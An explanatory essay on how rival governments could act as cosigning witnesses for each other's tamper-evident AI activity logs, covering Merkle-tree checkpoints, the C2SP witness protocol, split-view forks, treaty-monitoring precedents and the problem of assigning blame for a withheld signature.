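# Rival States as Cosigning Witnesses of Each Other's AI Activity Logs

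## Logs, checkpoints and witnesses, and why an AI agreement might use them

Witness cosigning is a computer security technique that stops the keeper of a record from quietly rewriting it or showing different versions to different people. Outside parties, called witnesses, check each new summary of the record against the last one they signed, then add their own signatures. Researchers proposed it for the organizations that vouch for websites, clocks and software updates. Rival governments could also use it to monitor an agreement that limits AI development.

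In that setting, each government or laboratory would keep an activity log, an append-only list of records of what its AI systems or AI chips did. The log owner is whoever runs the log and holds its signing key. At regular intervals, such as every hour, the log owner would sign a checkpoint, a short statement that gives the log's size and a single string committing the owner to every entry so far. A server belonging to the rival government would act as witness. It would check that entries have only been added since the previous checkpoint, then send back a cosignature, its own timestamped signature. A relying party, anyone who later uses the checkpoint as evidence, such as an inspectorate or a third country, could then see both signatures. The entries would stay with the log owner unless they were needed for an audit.

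### What an entry might record

The contents of the log depend on what the agreement limits. If it limits what AI agents do, the natural entry is an action. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for reconstructing accidents in multi-agent systems, puts recorders at five points that an agent must pass through to act: model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory writes and task delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries in sequence, so a missing record leaves a gap. *Mandato* (2026) instead logs decisions about what an agent may do, and *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a complete agent session as one unit.

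An agreement about training runs would focus on hardware instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that sit on every wire between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash, or fingerprint, of the traffic passing through. Each log entry contains only the fingerprint, so a rival learns nothing from it until the operator produces the traffic behind it.

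### A log of four entries that grows to six

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the scheme that most of these logs use. Changing one character of the file changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to work back from the string to the file. (Short, predictable entries are an exception, since a rival could hash its guesses and compare. A random number added to each entry removes that danger.)

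To build a Merkle tree from a log with four entries, the owner hashes each entry to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, hashes those in pairs to get h12 and h34, and then hashes h12 and h34 together to get a single root, R4. If anyone alters entry 2, h2 changes, which changes h12 and therefore R4. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* specifies a format in which a checkpoint at this stage consists of the log's name, the number of entries and the root, followed by the owner's signature.

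Now the log gains entries 5 and 6. The tree keeps the first four entries together as a block and hangs the new pair beside them:

```
R6 = H(R4, h56)
├── R4 = H(h12, h34)
│   ├── h12 = H(h1, h2)
│   └── h34 = H(h3, h4)
└── h56 = H(h5, h6)
```

A witness that signed the four-entry checkpoint already holds R4. To check the new checkpoint, it needs one more string, h56, which is the consistency proof. It hashes R4 and h56 together and compares the result with the root that the owner signed. If they match, the new log contains the original four entries unchanged, and the witness has confirmed this without reading any of the six entries. If the owner had rewritten entry 2 in the meantime, the new root would be computed from a different hash of the first four entries, and the owner could find no string that combines with the old R4 to produce that root.

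Most consistency proofs contain more than one hash, but they stay short because their length grows with the number of levels in the tree, not the number of entries. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to the actions of AI agents, cites a result that a log of 80 million events needs about 3 kilobytes of proof. The same tree lets the owner reveal one entry without revealing the rest. To show that entry 3 belongs to the four-entry log, the owner hands over entry 3 with h4 and h12, and an auditor recomputes R4.

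### A fork in the same log

Suppose that entries 5 and 6 record a training run larger than the agreement allows. The log owner prepares a second pair, 5′ and 6′, which show the same chips answering ordinary chatbot queries during the same hours. It gives the true version to an allied government that shares its data centres and the false one to its rival. Both versions correctly extend the four-entry log, so each passes the check of anyone who has seen only R4. Neither version extends the other, so the log has forked. A fork is called a split view when, as here, each version goes to a different audience.

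If the ally and the rival compared their checkpoints, they would find the same name, the same size and valid signatures from the same key, but different roots. Under *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a log must never sign a checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it signed earlier, and two checkpoints are inconsistent when no consistency proof can connect them. But the comparison may never happen. An ally may not want to show its copy to the rival, and a third country may not know that another copy exists. Cosigning builds the comparison into the checkpoint, because a witness that has signed one branch keeps a record of it and can check the other branch against that record.

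### One request to a witness, step by step

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification from the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), covers a single transaction, in which a log sends a checkpoint to a witness and the witness returns either a cosignature or an error. The witness starts with a list of the logs it watches and the public keys it trusts for each. It has to store only the latest checkpoint it signed for each log.

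The specification gives the example of a log named example.com/behind-the-sofa, which had 20,852,014 entries when the witness last signed and has since gained 149. The log owner sends the witness a message that starts with the old size, 20852014. The consistency proof follows, with one hash per line and at most 63 lines. After a blank line, the message ends with the new checkpoint, which includes the new size, 20852163, the new root and the owner's signature. The printed example shows only four proof hashes. A full proof for these two sizes works out to 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, which is small for a log of twenty million entries.

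The witness then runs a series of checks, each with its own refusal.

| The witness checks that | If not, it answers |
|---|---|
| it knows the log that the checkpoint names | 404 Not Found |
| the signature comes from a key it trusts for that log | 403 Forbidden |
| the old size is no larger than the new size | 400 Bad Request |
| the old size equals the size it last cosigned, or zero if it has never cosigned this log | 409 Conflict, with the size it has on record |
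| the consistency proof connects the old checkpoint to the new one | 422 Unprocessable Entity |
| where both sizes are equal, both roots are equal too | 409 Conflict |

A witness returns code 409 in two very different situations. The first is routine and happens when an owner has lost track of what the witness last signed. The owner reads the correct size from the reply and tries again. (An owner with no record may deliberately send an old size of zero to learn the correct one.) The second is a fork, where the owner presents a different root for a size the witness has already signed.

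In the six-entry log, once the rival's witness has signed R6, the owner cannot get it to sign R6′. If the owner gives the old size as four, the witness replies that it has six on record, and if the owner gives six, the roots won't match. An honest second witness that has seen only the first four entries would still sign R6′, which is why the number of required cosignatures matters so much. A witness must refuse to cosign a properly signed checkpoint if the accompanying proof fails, but it may keep the request because the owner's signature might be evidence of misconduct.

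When every check passes, the witness saves the new checkpoint and returns code 200 with its cosignature, which must include a timestamp. The specification recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, which is a sensible precaution for evidence that may be needed for decades. The log owner attaches the cosignature to the checkpoint, and anyone with the witness's public key can then verify it offline. If the log has no new entries, its owner can resubmit the same checkpoint to get a new timestamp.

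The specification requires the witness to compare sizes and save the new checkpoint in one indivisible step, and to answer only after that. Without this rule, a witness could sign both sides of a fork. For example, a witness that last signed a four-entry checkpoint might receive two requests at once, one for five entries and one for six. Both pass the checks against the four-entry root. The witness records size six and signs, then the slower request overwrites the record with size five, and the witness signs that too. These two signatures are consistent, because the six-entry log extends the five-entry one, but the witness now has five entries on record although it has signed six. The owner can then offer a different sixth entry with a valid proof from size five, and the witness will sign it. A crash can cause the same problem if the witness answers before saving. Hostile states have a further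 reason to follow the rule, because an outsider would find it hard to tell this bug from deliberate double-signing.

The specification does not yet settle how monitors, who read the entries themselves, can be sure that they are reading the same branch as everyone else. In an AI agreement, the auditor who opens a sample of entries has the monitor's role. The auditor could make sure of this by accepting an entry only with a proof that places it under a checkpoint the rivals have cosigned.

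### Where witness cosigning came from

Tamper-evident logs are older than witnesses. *NovaFabric* traces their history from the linked timestamps of Haber and Stornetta to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that records the certificates behind secure websites and uses the Merkle-tree design at internet scale. Those logs protect a user who can reach them, but they do much less for a user whose network connection is controlled by an attacker, who can block the honest servers and supply a false log instead.

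Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed a protocol called CoSi in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. It is for authorities that sign certificates, timestamps or log records. Before publishing a statement, the authority collects cosignatures from witnesses and attaches them, so a user's device can check them without contacting anyone. An attacker who has stolen the authority's key must then also steal many witnesses' keys, or submit the forgery to honest witnesses and risk exposure. Witnesses can check, for instance, that a logging authority signs its records in order and does not revise history, even if they don't know whether the records are true. The prototype collected cosignatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, and Syta and colleagues tested it with as many as 33,000. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency server required a 315-line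 change.

An AI agreement would need far fewer witnesses. Syta and colleagues regard a plain list of separate signatures as practical for tens of witnesses and perhaps a few hundred, and few treaties would have more than that. The larger difference is that the log owner is itself the suspect in an AI agreement, whereas much of the CoSi paper is about protecting an authority from thieves and from governments that might coerce it. The protocol still applies, because a witness runs the same checks whether a thief or the rightful owner holds the key.

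### What AI verification proposals ask of logs

The idea of a tamper-evident log in an AI treaty goes back at least to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which gives a log of chip activity as its example of a mechanism that could be built into AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how an inspector might use such records. Data centre operators keep registries of what their chips did, and a verifier has some of the declared jobs rerun in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this requires access to code that a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker,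 Kulp and colleagues (2025) include chips that log traces of their own activity among six possible layers of verification, and expect the hardware-based layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

A registry that its operator can still edit is of limited use in a spot check. An operator that learns which jobs the verifier wants to see could adjust those records before handing them over, and the re-run would then match the adjusted records. The operator therefore has to commit to the record before the verifier picks the sample, and this is the strongest reason for an AI agreement to borrow from transparency logs. Once the operator has committed, even a modest sample can detect rare misreporting. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand, however large the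 data centre.

The 2026 working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* obtains the commitment by giving the hashes to the rival. Devices inside the data centre hash the network traffic and sign the hashes, which go to the verifier, in the hardest case a hostile state. The operator keeps the traffic itself and monitors a copy of the outgoing signal to check that only hashes leave the building. Both sides store the hashes. Later the verifier names some of them, and the operator must produce the matching traffic inside a sealed environment on its own premises. This works well between two parties, but if they disagree about which hashes were sent, a third country has less evidence for judging who is right. A checkpoint signed by both would provide some. The draft comes close to this idea once, in a question to readers about whether the devices should also sign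 the roots of Merkle trees, so that an operator could not drop hashes on their way to the verifier.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the records to an institution instead. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China requiring each country to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it starts. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to produce tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access when something looked wrong.

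Daley also objects that even a series of aggregate reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival can store the reports and analyse them later with better tools. This applies directly to checkpoints, because each one states the number of entries in the log (149 in the C2SP example). A witness that signs every hour can therefore work out how many entries were added in that hour. An owner could hide the pattern by adding blank entries so that the log grows by the same number every hour. This would take few resources, but the agreement would have to permit it from the start, or the blank entries would look suspicious.

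None of these proposals makes rival states cosign each other's checkpoints. In the working draft, the rival stores hashes but does not countersign them, and Daley's secretariat is a single recipient. HANSARD calls for independent witnesses in separate organisations to corroborate a finding before anyone names a culprit, but its witnesses are recording devices at the companies involved, such as the model provider and the firm that deployed the agents. Using rival governments as cosigners is an extrapolation from these designs and the C2SP protocol, and no published trial shows how states would behave in that role.

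Diplomacy had not come near this level of detail by late 2026. At a Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026), but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. On November 20, after a further meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

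## What a rival's cosignature proves, and to whom

*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a C2SP specification, defines a cosignature roughly as a witness's statement that, as of a given time, the largest consistent tree the witness has observed for a log has a given root hash. In the recommended ML-DSA-44 format, the witness signs a fixed label, its own name, the time, the log's name, the range of entries covered and the root hash. The signature does not cover anything else on the checkpoint.

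Suppose a rival's witness signs a log of 5,000 entries at noon. The owner may hold 400 more entries that it has not submitted, and the signature would still be correct, because the witness had seen no larger log. The signature also does not rule out a fork, in which the owner shows different versions of the log to different parties. Rasmus Dahlberg made this point in November 2022 on the mailing list of Sigsum, a system for logging signatures on files such as software updates. He wrote that a cosignature means only that nobody has presented a split view to this particular witness.

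The signature is also no evidence that the entries are true. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) is a draft standard for this kind of log, in which the entries stay with their owner. Witnessed checkpoints can prove that an entry existed by a certain time, that nobody has since reordered or removed entries, and that a range of entries shown to an auditor has no gaps. They cannot prove that the owner logged everything it did, or that it keeps no other log.

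A state could therefore hide a forbidden training run without forking the log. It could record the run as chatbot traffic and show everyone the same false record, or leave the chips out of the log altogether. Every honest witness would sign in either case, and would also sign a truthful record of the run, because witnesses never see the entries. A cosignature is thus no evidence that the activity was lawful. Checking that requires inspectors, chip inventories and sensors.

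### Why the first cosignature carries no history

A witness compares each new checkpoint with an earlier one, but it has nothing to compare the first checkpoint with. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the owner's first request gives an old size of zero and an empty proof, so the witness checks the owner's signature and then signs whatever root it receives. An owner could write a million entries the night before an agreement takes effect, backdate them across the previous year, and have a valid cosignature on all of them by morning.

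Niels Möller began the Sigsum discussion, in *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, by asking what a verifier learns from one cosignature alone. He suggested that it describes the state of the witness, which now has the information it needs to notice a later rewrite, and makes no claim about the log. Dahlberg partly disagreed, arguing that the witness does claim that the log has only grown, as far as it can see, though he granted that this claim is trivial the first time it signs. Möller replied that such a claim needs a pair of cosignatures, which shows that every entry in the smaller tree is still in the larger one. Someone who holds only one has to assume that it is the witness's first.

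After Sigsum had added timestamps to its cosignatures, Möller divided their meaning into three claims:

- The witness has observed this tree, published by this log.
- As of the stated time, it is the most recent tree the witness has seen from the log.
- The tree includes every entry from the log that the witness has ever cosigned.

An inspectorate would rely mostly on the last of these. If an auditor samples the latest tree that an honest rival has cosigned, the sample is drawn from every entry the rival has ever cosigned, and the owner cannot have removed an awkward one beforehand. But if the rival first signed last week, the cosigned record may go back no further than that.

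An agreement could deal with this by having all the witnesses sign the log when it contains only an agreed opening entry, which leaves no earlier history to doubt. They would then have to store old checkpoints, which Mih recommends partly because they limit what a thief can do with a stolen log key. A third country that receives the opening checkpoint, the current one and the proof linking them can check the whole span for itself. A state that becomes a witness two years later starts with no record, so its signature alone adds no assurance about those two years. The same is true of a witness whose server has lost its data.

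### Three states and one log

In this example, state A keeps an activity log, B is its rival, and a third country, C, is deciding whether to believe A. At noon on 1 March, A signs a checkpoint for 5,000 entries and sends it to B, whose witness cosigns it. In entry 3,120, A declares that a cluster of chips was used throughout February to answer chatbot queries.

B can detect that A has rewritten the log if B has stored an earlier checkpoint, even one it didn't cosign. For example, if A alters entry 3,120 in April, the next consistency proof from the March root that B stored will fail.

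C has a checkpoint from A but cannot tell from it alone whether B received the same one. B's cosignature shows C that A had shown B this root, and that by noon on 1 March B had seen no larger consistent tree. C can check this without asking B's government, which may be slow to answer. C also has some reason to believe B, because a rival gains little by helping A hide a fork. But Möller noted that if a log's users and its monitors trust entirely different witnesses, the log can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing. A could likewise give C and a fourth country different histories if C looks only for B's signature and the fourth country looks only for another witness's.

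B's cosignature gives A a receipt for its log entries. Suppose that in June B accuses A of using the cluster for a forbidden training run in February and inserting entry 3,120 afterwards as cover. A can hand over the entry, the short list of hashes that places it under the March root, and B's cosignature on that root. B can no longer claim that A wrote the entry in June, because B's key signed a root that already committed to it.

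Timestamping services have long offered receipts of this kind. Syta and colleagues describe how such a service signs the hash of a document, such as a design awaiting a patent, so that its owner can later reveal the document and prove to a third party that it existed when the hash was signed. For AI activity logs, B's signature makes the date more credible because B has no obvious motive to backdate a record in A's favour. A date from A's own server would rest only on A's word, and one from A's ally might be little better.

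The receipt still proves less than A might claim. According to Mih, an owner can backdate an entry by as much as the interval between checkpoints plus the witness's delay. That is about an hour for an hourly log, but if A filed checkpoints monthly, it could have invented its account of February on the last day of the month. The receipt also shows only that B's server received a root and a number. No official in B need have read entry 3,120, so A cannot argue that B knew about the cluster and raised no objection. Finally, the receipt rebuts the charge that A made up the entry in June, but the entry may still be false, since A could have made it up in February.

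The log owner is often the party that most wants the rival's signature. A can show B's cosignature to the world, but B learns nothing from its own signature. B would benefit from C's cosignature on the same checkpoint, because B would learn from it that A had not shown C a different version of the log. The information in a cosignature is useful to everyone except the state that gives it. This is a deduction from the definition of a cosignature, and B may have other reasons to sign, such as getting A's signature on B's log in return. B can also use its signature as a bargaining chip, because A wants it and B can do without it.

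### Simmons's host and monitor

The closest precedent comes from monitoring nuclear tests. For nearly two decades, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on authenticating data from treaty monitoring equipment, such as a seismic station that one country places on another's territory to detect underground explosions. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, documented the work in a series of papers. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he calls the two sides the host and the monitor and presumes that both are deceitful.

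The host could alter the readings on their way out of the country. The monitor could also forge a record of an explosion and attribute it to the host's station, and the host could disown a genuine record by calling it a forgery. *The Practice of Authentication* (Simmons, 1986) describes the last two dangers in general terms. A receiver may try to convince a third party that the sender wrote something he did not, or a sender may disavow a message he did send. Cryptographers knew this as the customer-broker scenario.

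Authentication with a shared secret does not protect the sender and receiver from each other. Simmons gives the example of a US military protocol in which the two hold matching sealed packets, each containing the same short random code. The sender opens his packet, adds the code to his message and encrypts the result. An outsider who has to guess a code of r bits succeeds with probability 2^-r, or about one in a million for 20 bits. But the receiver holds the same code, so he could have written the message himself, and an arbitrator could not tell which of them did.

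With public-key signatures, the station signs each reading with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify it. The monitor no longer needs a secret that would let it forge readings, and the host can inspect everything that leaves its territory because signed readings can be sent unencrypted. But somebody has to create the private key, and if the monitor built the station, it may have kept a copy. The host can raise that possibility whenever a reading embarrasses it.

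Simmons's solution was to share control of the keys. Each party contributes an authentication channel and the station combines them, so each party has to trust only the part it supplied. With public-key signatures, the station could hold one private key from the host, one from the monitor and perhaps one from a third country, and sign every reading with all of them. The monitor could not forge a record of an explosion without the host's key, so the host could not dismiss a genuine record as the monitor's forgery. Neither could discredit the data by leaking its own key, because the other parties would still trust theirs. Simmons concludes that all the parties would have to act together to produce an undetectable forgery, and that the scheme can also persuade outside arbiters.

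Signatures on an activity log divide the power to forge in much the same way. B cannot invent a checkpoint without A's key, and A cannot easily disown one that bears its signature. B's cosignature stops B from denying that it received the checkpoint. However, B can withhold its cosignature by switching off its witness, which is a server on B's own territory. The host of a station that holds every party's key cannot withhold signatures from readings it dislikes, because the station signs each one automatically.

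Simmons also assumes that the equipment works, and considers only what someone might do to the data afterwards. This is reasonable for a seismometer that both sides have examined, but it is reasonable for an activity log only if devices that both sides trust write the entries. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes sensors built for this purpose in arms control: door switches, motion detectors and cameras that sign their data at the source, number every message, and destroy their private key if someone tampers with the enclosure. Similar devices in a data centre could provide evidence that individual entries are true, which a cosignature does not.

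### How the test-ban network authenticates its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of stations, the International Monitoring System. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommended public-key authentication for a treaty with many members, and its use at all critical stations. With a shared secret, every government able to check a reading could also forge one, so the case against shared secrets is stronger with many members than with two. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, called for the same protection for commands sent to the stations. Craft, in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, added that signatures require a way to generate and distribute keys that the parties can trust.

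The network that followed has most of these features. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), the equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, and the station sends the switch's state with its data. A security token generates the station's keys. The public key goes to a certificate authority through a portal run by the treaty's technical secretariat, and the station signs each frame of data. The International Data Centre and the members' national data centres each fetch the station's certificate and check the signatures themselves. If a signature fails, the International Data Centre does not use the data to detect events.

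Commands are signed too, so that an intruder cannot secretly recalibrate a detector. Monitoring the network also includes checking for sudden changes in a station's background readings and comparing its signals with those from other stations. These checks could expose a muffled sensor even though its signatures would still be valid.

The test-ban network is a good precedent for governments relying on digital signatures under a treaty, but it offers little guidance on whether they would sign each other's records, because it doesn't require rivals to cosign anything. National centres can check the network's signed data themselves, whereas witnesses to an AI activity log see only its checkpoints.

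### When a signature looks like an endorsement

When a government signs something, people usually assume that it agrees. Officials in B might worry that the press would treat thousands of hourly cosignatures as approval of A's conduct, and A would have good reason to encourage this. If a violation came to light, B would have to explain why it had repeatedly cosigned a log that hid the violation. Under the C2SP definition, a cosignature doesn't imply that B approved of A's conduct or helped to hide the violation, but few people will look the definition up. Mih's draft forbids producers from presenting witnessed status as evidence that records are accurate, and an agreement could impose the same rule on log owners.

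As the log's owner, A can also add optional extension lines to a checkpoint, including one claiming that B has confirmed the log's compliance. In the older Ed25519 format, B's signature covers that line, even though *Transparency Log Cosignatures* gives it no meaning unless B declares otherwise. A could then display the claim beside B's valid signature. The ML-DSA-44 format prevents this by leaving extension lines out of the signed message. That message still includes the log's name, so B should refuse to watch a log with a name like "verified-peaceful-ai".

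B cannot put a disclaimer in the extension lines either, since the owner writes them, but it could attach one to its key. The specification lets a witness's operator make "additional statements" about what its signatures mean, as long as they do not conflict with the basic definition. The operator must communicate them separately to whoever decides which signatures to accept, and each combination of key and signature format must have one fixed set of statements. In an annex to the agreement, B could declare that a signature from its witness key means that it observed the tree, and implies no view about whether the entries are true, complete or lawful. It could not disclaim the observation, because every set of statements must include the basic definition.

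The same mechanism allows stronger signatures under other keys. Under *Transparency Log Mirrors*, a mirror cosigns only after it has stored the log's contents and made them accessible. It must use a different name from any ordinary witness that the same operator runs. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, also gives different meanings to signatures on one log. The authority that issues website certificates signs to assert that it issued the contents, while other cosigners verify that the log operates correctly. For checks that take too long to finish before signing, Syta and colleagues suggested collecting two signatures from each witness, one for having seen a statement and one for having validated it.

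A is unlikely to accept B as a mirror, since that would mean handing over the entries. B could instead have one key for observation, which its server uses every hour, and another for inspection, which officials use once a quarter after auditing a sample. A would then find it harder to pass off the hourly signatures as approval. But a missing inspection signature could look like an accusation when the inspectors are merely running late. It may be simpler for B to keep only the observation key and have its inspectors write reports explaining what they checked and what they still doubt.

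## Whether a missing signature can be blamed on the witness

Suppose on 2 April A publishes a new checkpoint without B's cosignature. A says it sent the checkpoint to B's witness at noon and that B refused to sign. B says nothing arrived. Either could be lying, since B might withhold a signature to put pressure on A, and A might invent a refusal to make B look obstructive. C, the third country, has to decide whom to believe.

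*Appending Data to Blockchain is not Sufficient for Non-repudiation of Receipt* (2023) separates evidence of origin, which comes from the sender's signature on a message, from evidence of receipt, which comes from the recipient's signed acknowledgement. In a fair exchange, both sides get their evidence or neither gets anything of value. Cosigning is not a fair exchange, because B has A's signed checkpoint as soon as it arrives, but A has no evidence of receipt until B replies. The cosignature is the only acknowledgement, so if B does not supply it, A cannot prove that B received the checkpoint.

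### Two histories that look the same

C cannot settle the matter by investigating A and B more thoroughly, as a comparison of two histories shows. In each, one state is honest and the other lies.

| | History 1: B is lying | History 2: A is lying |
|---|---|---|
| What happened at noon | A sent the checkpoint and B's witness discarded it | A signed the checkpoint but never sent it |
| What A tells C | "We sent it at noon" | "We sent it at noon" |
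| What B tells C | "Nothing arrived" | "Nothing arrived" |
| What C holds | A checkpoint signed by A and not by B | A checkpoint signed by A and not by B |

C can assign blame only from what it has seen, which is the same in both histories, so any rule it uses must give the same verdict in both. If C blames B, it convicts an innocent state in the second history, and if it blames A, it does so in the first. To avoid ever convicting an innocent state, C must blame nobody, and then the liar escapes in both. Judging by probabilities doesn't help, because if C blames a guilty B 70% of the time under some rule, it will also blame an innocent B 70% of the time under that rule.

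More evidence from A or B does not help C if either state could have produced it alone. A could show C a record of its outgoing traffic, but a dishonest A could get the same record by running the same software with the cable to B unplugged. An error code from B's witness is no better unless B signed it. It is also possible that both states are honest and the network lost the message, but even with a perfect network, C would need evidence from something that neither A nor B controls.

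### Exposed and suspected parties

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that distinguishes misbehaviour that leaves proof from misbehaviour that does not. It is for networks whose computers belong to organisations that may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of its messages, and several others audit that log. A computer is "exposed" once another holds signed proof that it broke the rules. It is only "suspected" while it has failed to acknowledge a message.

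An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, illustrates this with a server that accepts a file from one client and hides it from another. If the server replies that it has no such file, its signed reply contradicts its signed receipt for the file, and anyone can check the contradiction. If it acts as if the request never arrived, it produces no contradictory statement that could be shown to others.

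By the same reasoning, double-signing would expose B. So would a signed refusal of a valid checkpoint, because others could repeat the checks and find that they pass. If B stays silent, others can only suspect it, so the safest way for a witness to obstruct a log is to stay silent.

In PeerReview, a computer that gets no acknowledgement passes its message to the silent computer's auditors, who forward it as a challenge. The silent computer is suspected until it answers, either by accepting the message, if it missed it the first time, or by resending its earlier reply. Meanwhile, other computers can refuse to deal with it. Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee that no correct computer stays suspected forever, provided that a message sent often enough eventually gets through.

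C could do the same by taking A's request to B. If B then signs, it no longer matters who was telling the truth about noon. If B stays silent, C knows this first-hand but cannot prove it to a fourth country, because C might be inventing the silence to help A. The same two histories are possible again, with C in A's place.

Public blockchains make a similar distinction when they punish participants. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) surveys Tendermint, a protocol in which participants called validators put up deposits and sign blocks of transactions. A validator that signs two conflicting votes loses part of its deposit, because the votes prove the violation. One widely used implementation handles silence by counting the recent blocks that lack a validator's signature and removing the validator if there are too many.

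A missing signature in Tendermint may also be the fault of whoever collected the signatures. The validator that proposes the next block chooses which signatures on the previous block to record, as long as they carry more than two-thirds of the voting power. Similarly, A attaches the cosignatures to its own checkpoints and could leave out one that B had sent. B should therefore keep a copy of every cosignature it issues, which it can publish to refute a claim that it didn't sign.

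### What researchers have proved about blame for a stall

The most exact results on silence come from consensus protocols, in which a group of computers must agree on a single ordered list of transactions. If enough of them fall silent, the list stops growing. Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accountable Liveness* that the honest participants can prove who caused such a stall if and only if the network is unreliable less than half the time and fewer than half the participants are dishonest. The limit on the network applies to protocols that tolerate as many faults as is theoretically possible. Contradictory votes are much easier to punish, because a well-designed protocol can identify who cast them even when all but two participants are dishonest.

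The limit on dishonest participants comes from swapping roles. Suppose half the participants go silent, the list stalls, and the honest half assembles a proof against one of the silent ones. Now suppose the accused half was honest and the accusers were dishonest, ignoring every message from the other half but otherwise running the normal software. They would assemble the same proof, this time against an innocent participant. With only A and B, one dishonest participant is already half the total, so the argument reduces to the two histories above.

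The limit on the network has a similar proof. Suppose observers see one group cut off during the first half of a period and another group cut off during the second half. The first group may have faked its outage while the second outage was real, or the first outage may have been real and the second faked. If the network may really fail half the time, the observers cannot rule out either explanation.

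Within these limits, blame comes from a pattern over many short rounds. In each stalled round, participants name those whose messages they did not get. When the network is working, honest participants never name one another, so a majority cannot name an honest participant. If the network works in most rounds, anyone whom a majority names in most rounds must be dishonest. This simple rule can miss culprits, so Lewis-Pye and colleagues refine it to always find at least one. They suggest tens of hours as a plausible period over which to judge the internet. They also have to set a deadline, because without one a delayed transaction might still arrive and nobody could ever confirm a violation.

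Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vigil*, study a subtler form of misconduct, in which a participant ignores some of the others but behaves correctly towards the rest. They prove that outsiders cannot tell whether the participant stayed silent or the complainants are falsely denying that they received its messages. If up to eight participants may be dishonest, complaints from eight participants prove nothing, since all eight could be lying. If nine complain, at least one must be honest, which proves the silence if the network was working.

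That last condition matters in practice. Cheng and colleagues simulated 61 computers, of which at most 20 could be dishonest, and dropped 2% of messages at random. Accusing a computer after 21 complaints, one more than the dishonest computers could make by themselves, led to false accusations against 91.2% of the honest computers. Requiring a majority of 31 complaints reduced this to 0.002% (2 cases out of 82,000).

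The lower bar fails because 20 liars can complain about any computer, and one honest peer that missed a message from it then supplies the 21st complaint. Each honest computer has 40 honest peers. Even if each peer could miss only one message from it, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did, and a round involves several messages. Under the majority bar, 11 honest computers must miss messages from the same sender before it is falsely accused. That bar still led to false accusations against 46.5% of the honest computers at 5% loss, and against all of them at 10%.

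Results over real connections between Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo were similar. With 46 computers, 15 of them dishonest, and an average loss of 3.9%, a threshold of 21 complaints convicted at least ten honest computers at every setting. A threshold of 26 convicted no honest computers as long as a conviction required accusations in at least 16% of the rounds.

### What carries over to cosigning

These theorems concern consensus protocols, and cosigning does not require consensus. B can sign A's checkpoint without knowing whether any other witness has signed, and the others can still sign if B does not. The theorems therefore do not establish the two limits of one half for witnesses, and what follows is a deduction from the proofs.

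The argument from two histories applies here in full, because it depends only on what an outsider can see of the connection between A and B, not on what the messages are for.

Counting complaints is much less useful here than in a consensus protocol, where every participant expects messages from every other and a silent one may leave dozens of complainants. B owes its signature on A's log only to A, so withholding it produces one complaint, which proves nothing if A might be lying. More complaints would accumulate if B also ignored other states' logs, but a government that wanted to put pressure on A would have no reason to do that. Withholding signatures only from A is therefore both the most useful kind of withholding for B and the hardest to prove by counting complaints.

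Ordinary message loss should be less of a problem for witnesses than it was in the Vigil tests, where a message that missed its short round counted against the sender. A can resend the same request to B for hours. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing five in a row is about three in a billion. Real failures are not independent, and either state could cut the connection on purpose. But after a day of retries, C can reasonably discount random loss and ask whether the cause was an outage, sabotage or a decision not to sign.

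An agreement would also need a deadline, because without one B could always say that its signature was on the way. A consensus protocol needs a deadline for the same reason.

### How many relays it takes to certify delivery

Cheng and colleagues assume that nobody else can observe the connection between two participants, and they note that trusted relays would remove this limit. A and B could therefore agree to send requests through third countries. Each relay would pass A's request to B and sign a statement that it had done so.

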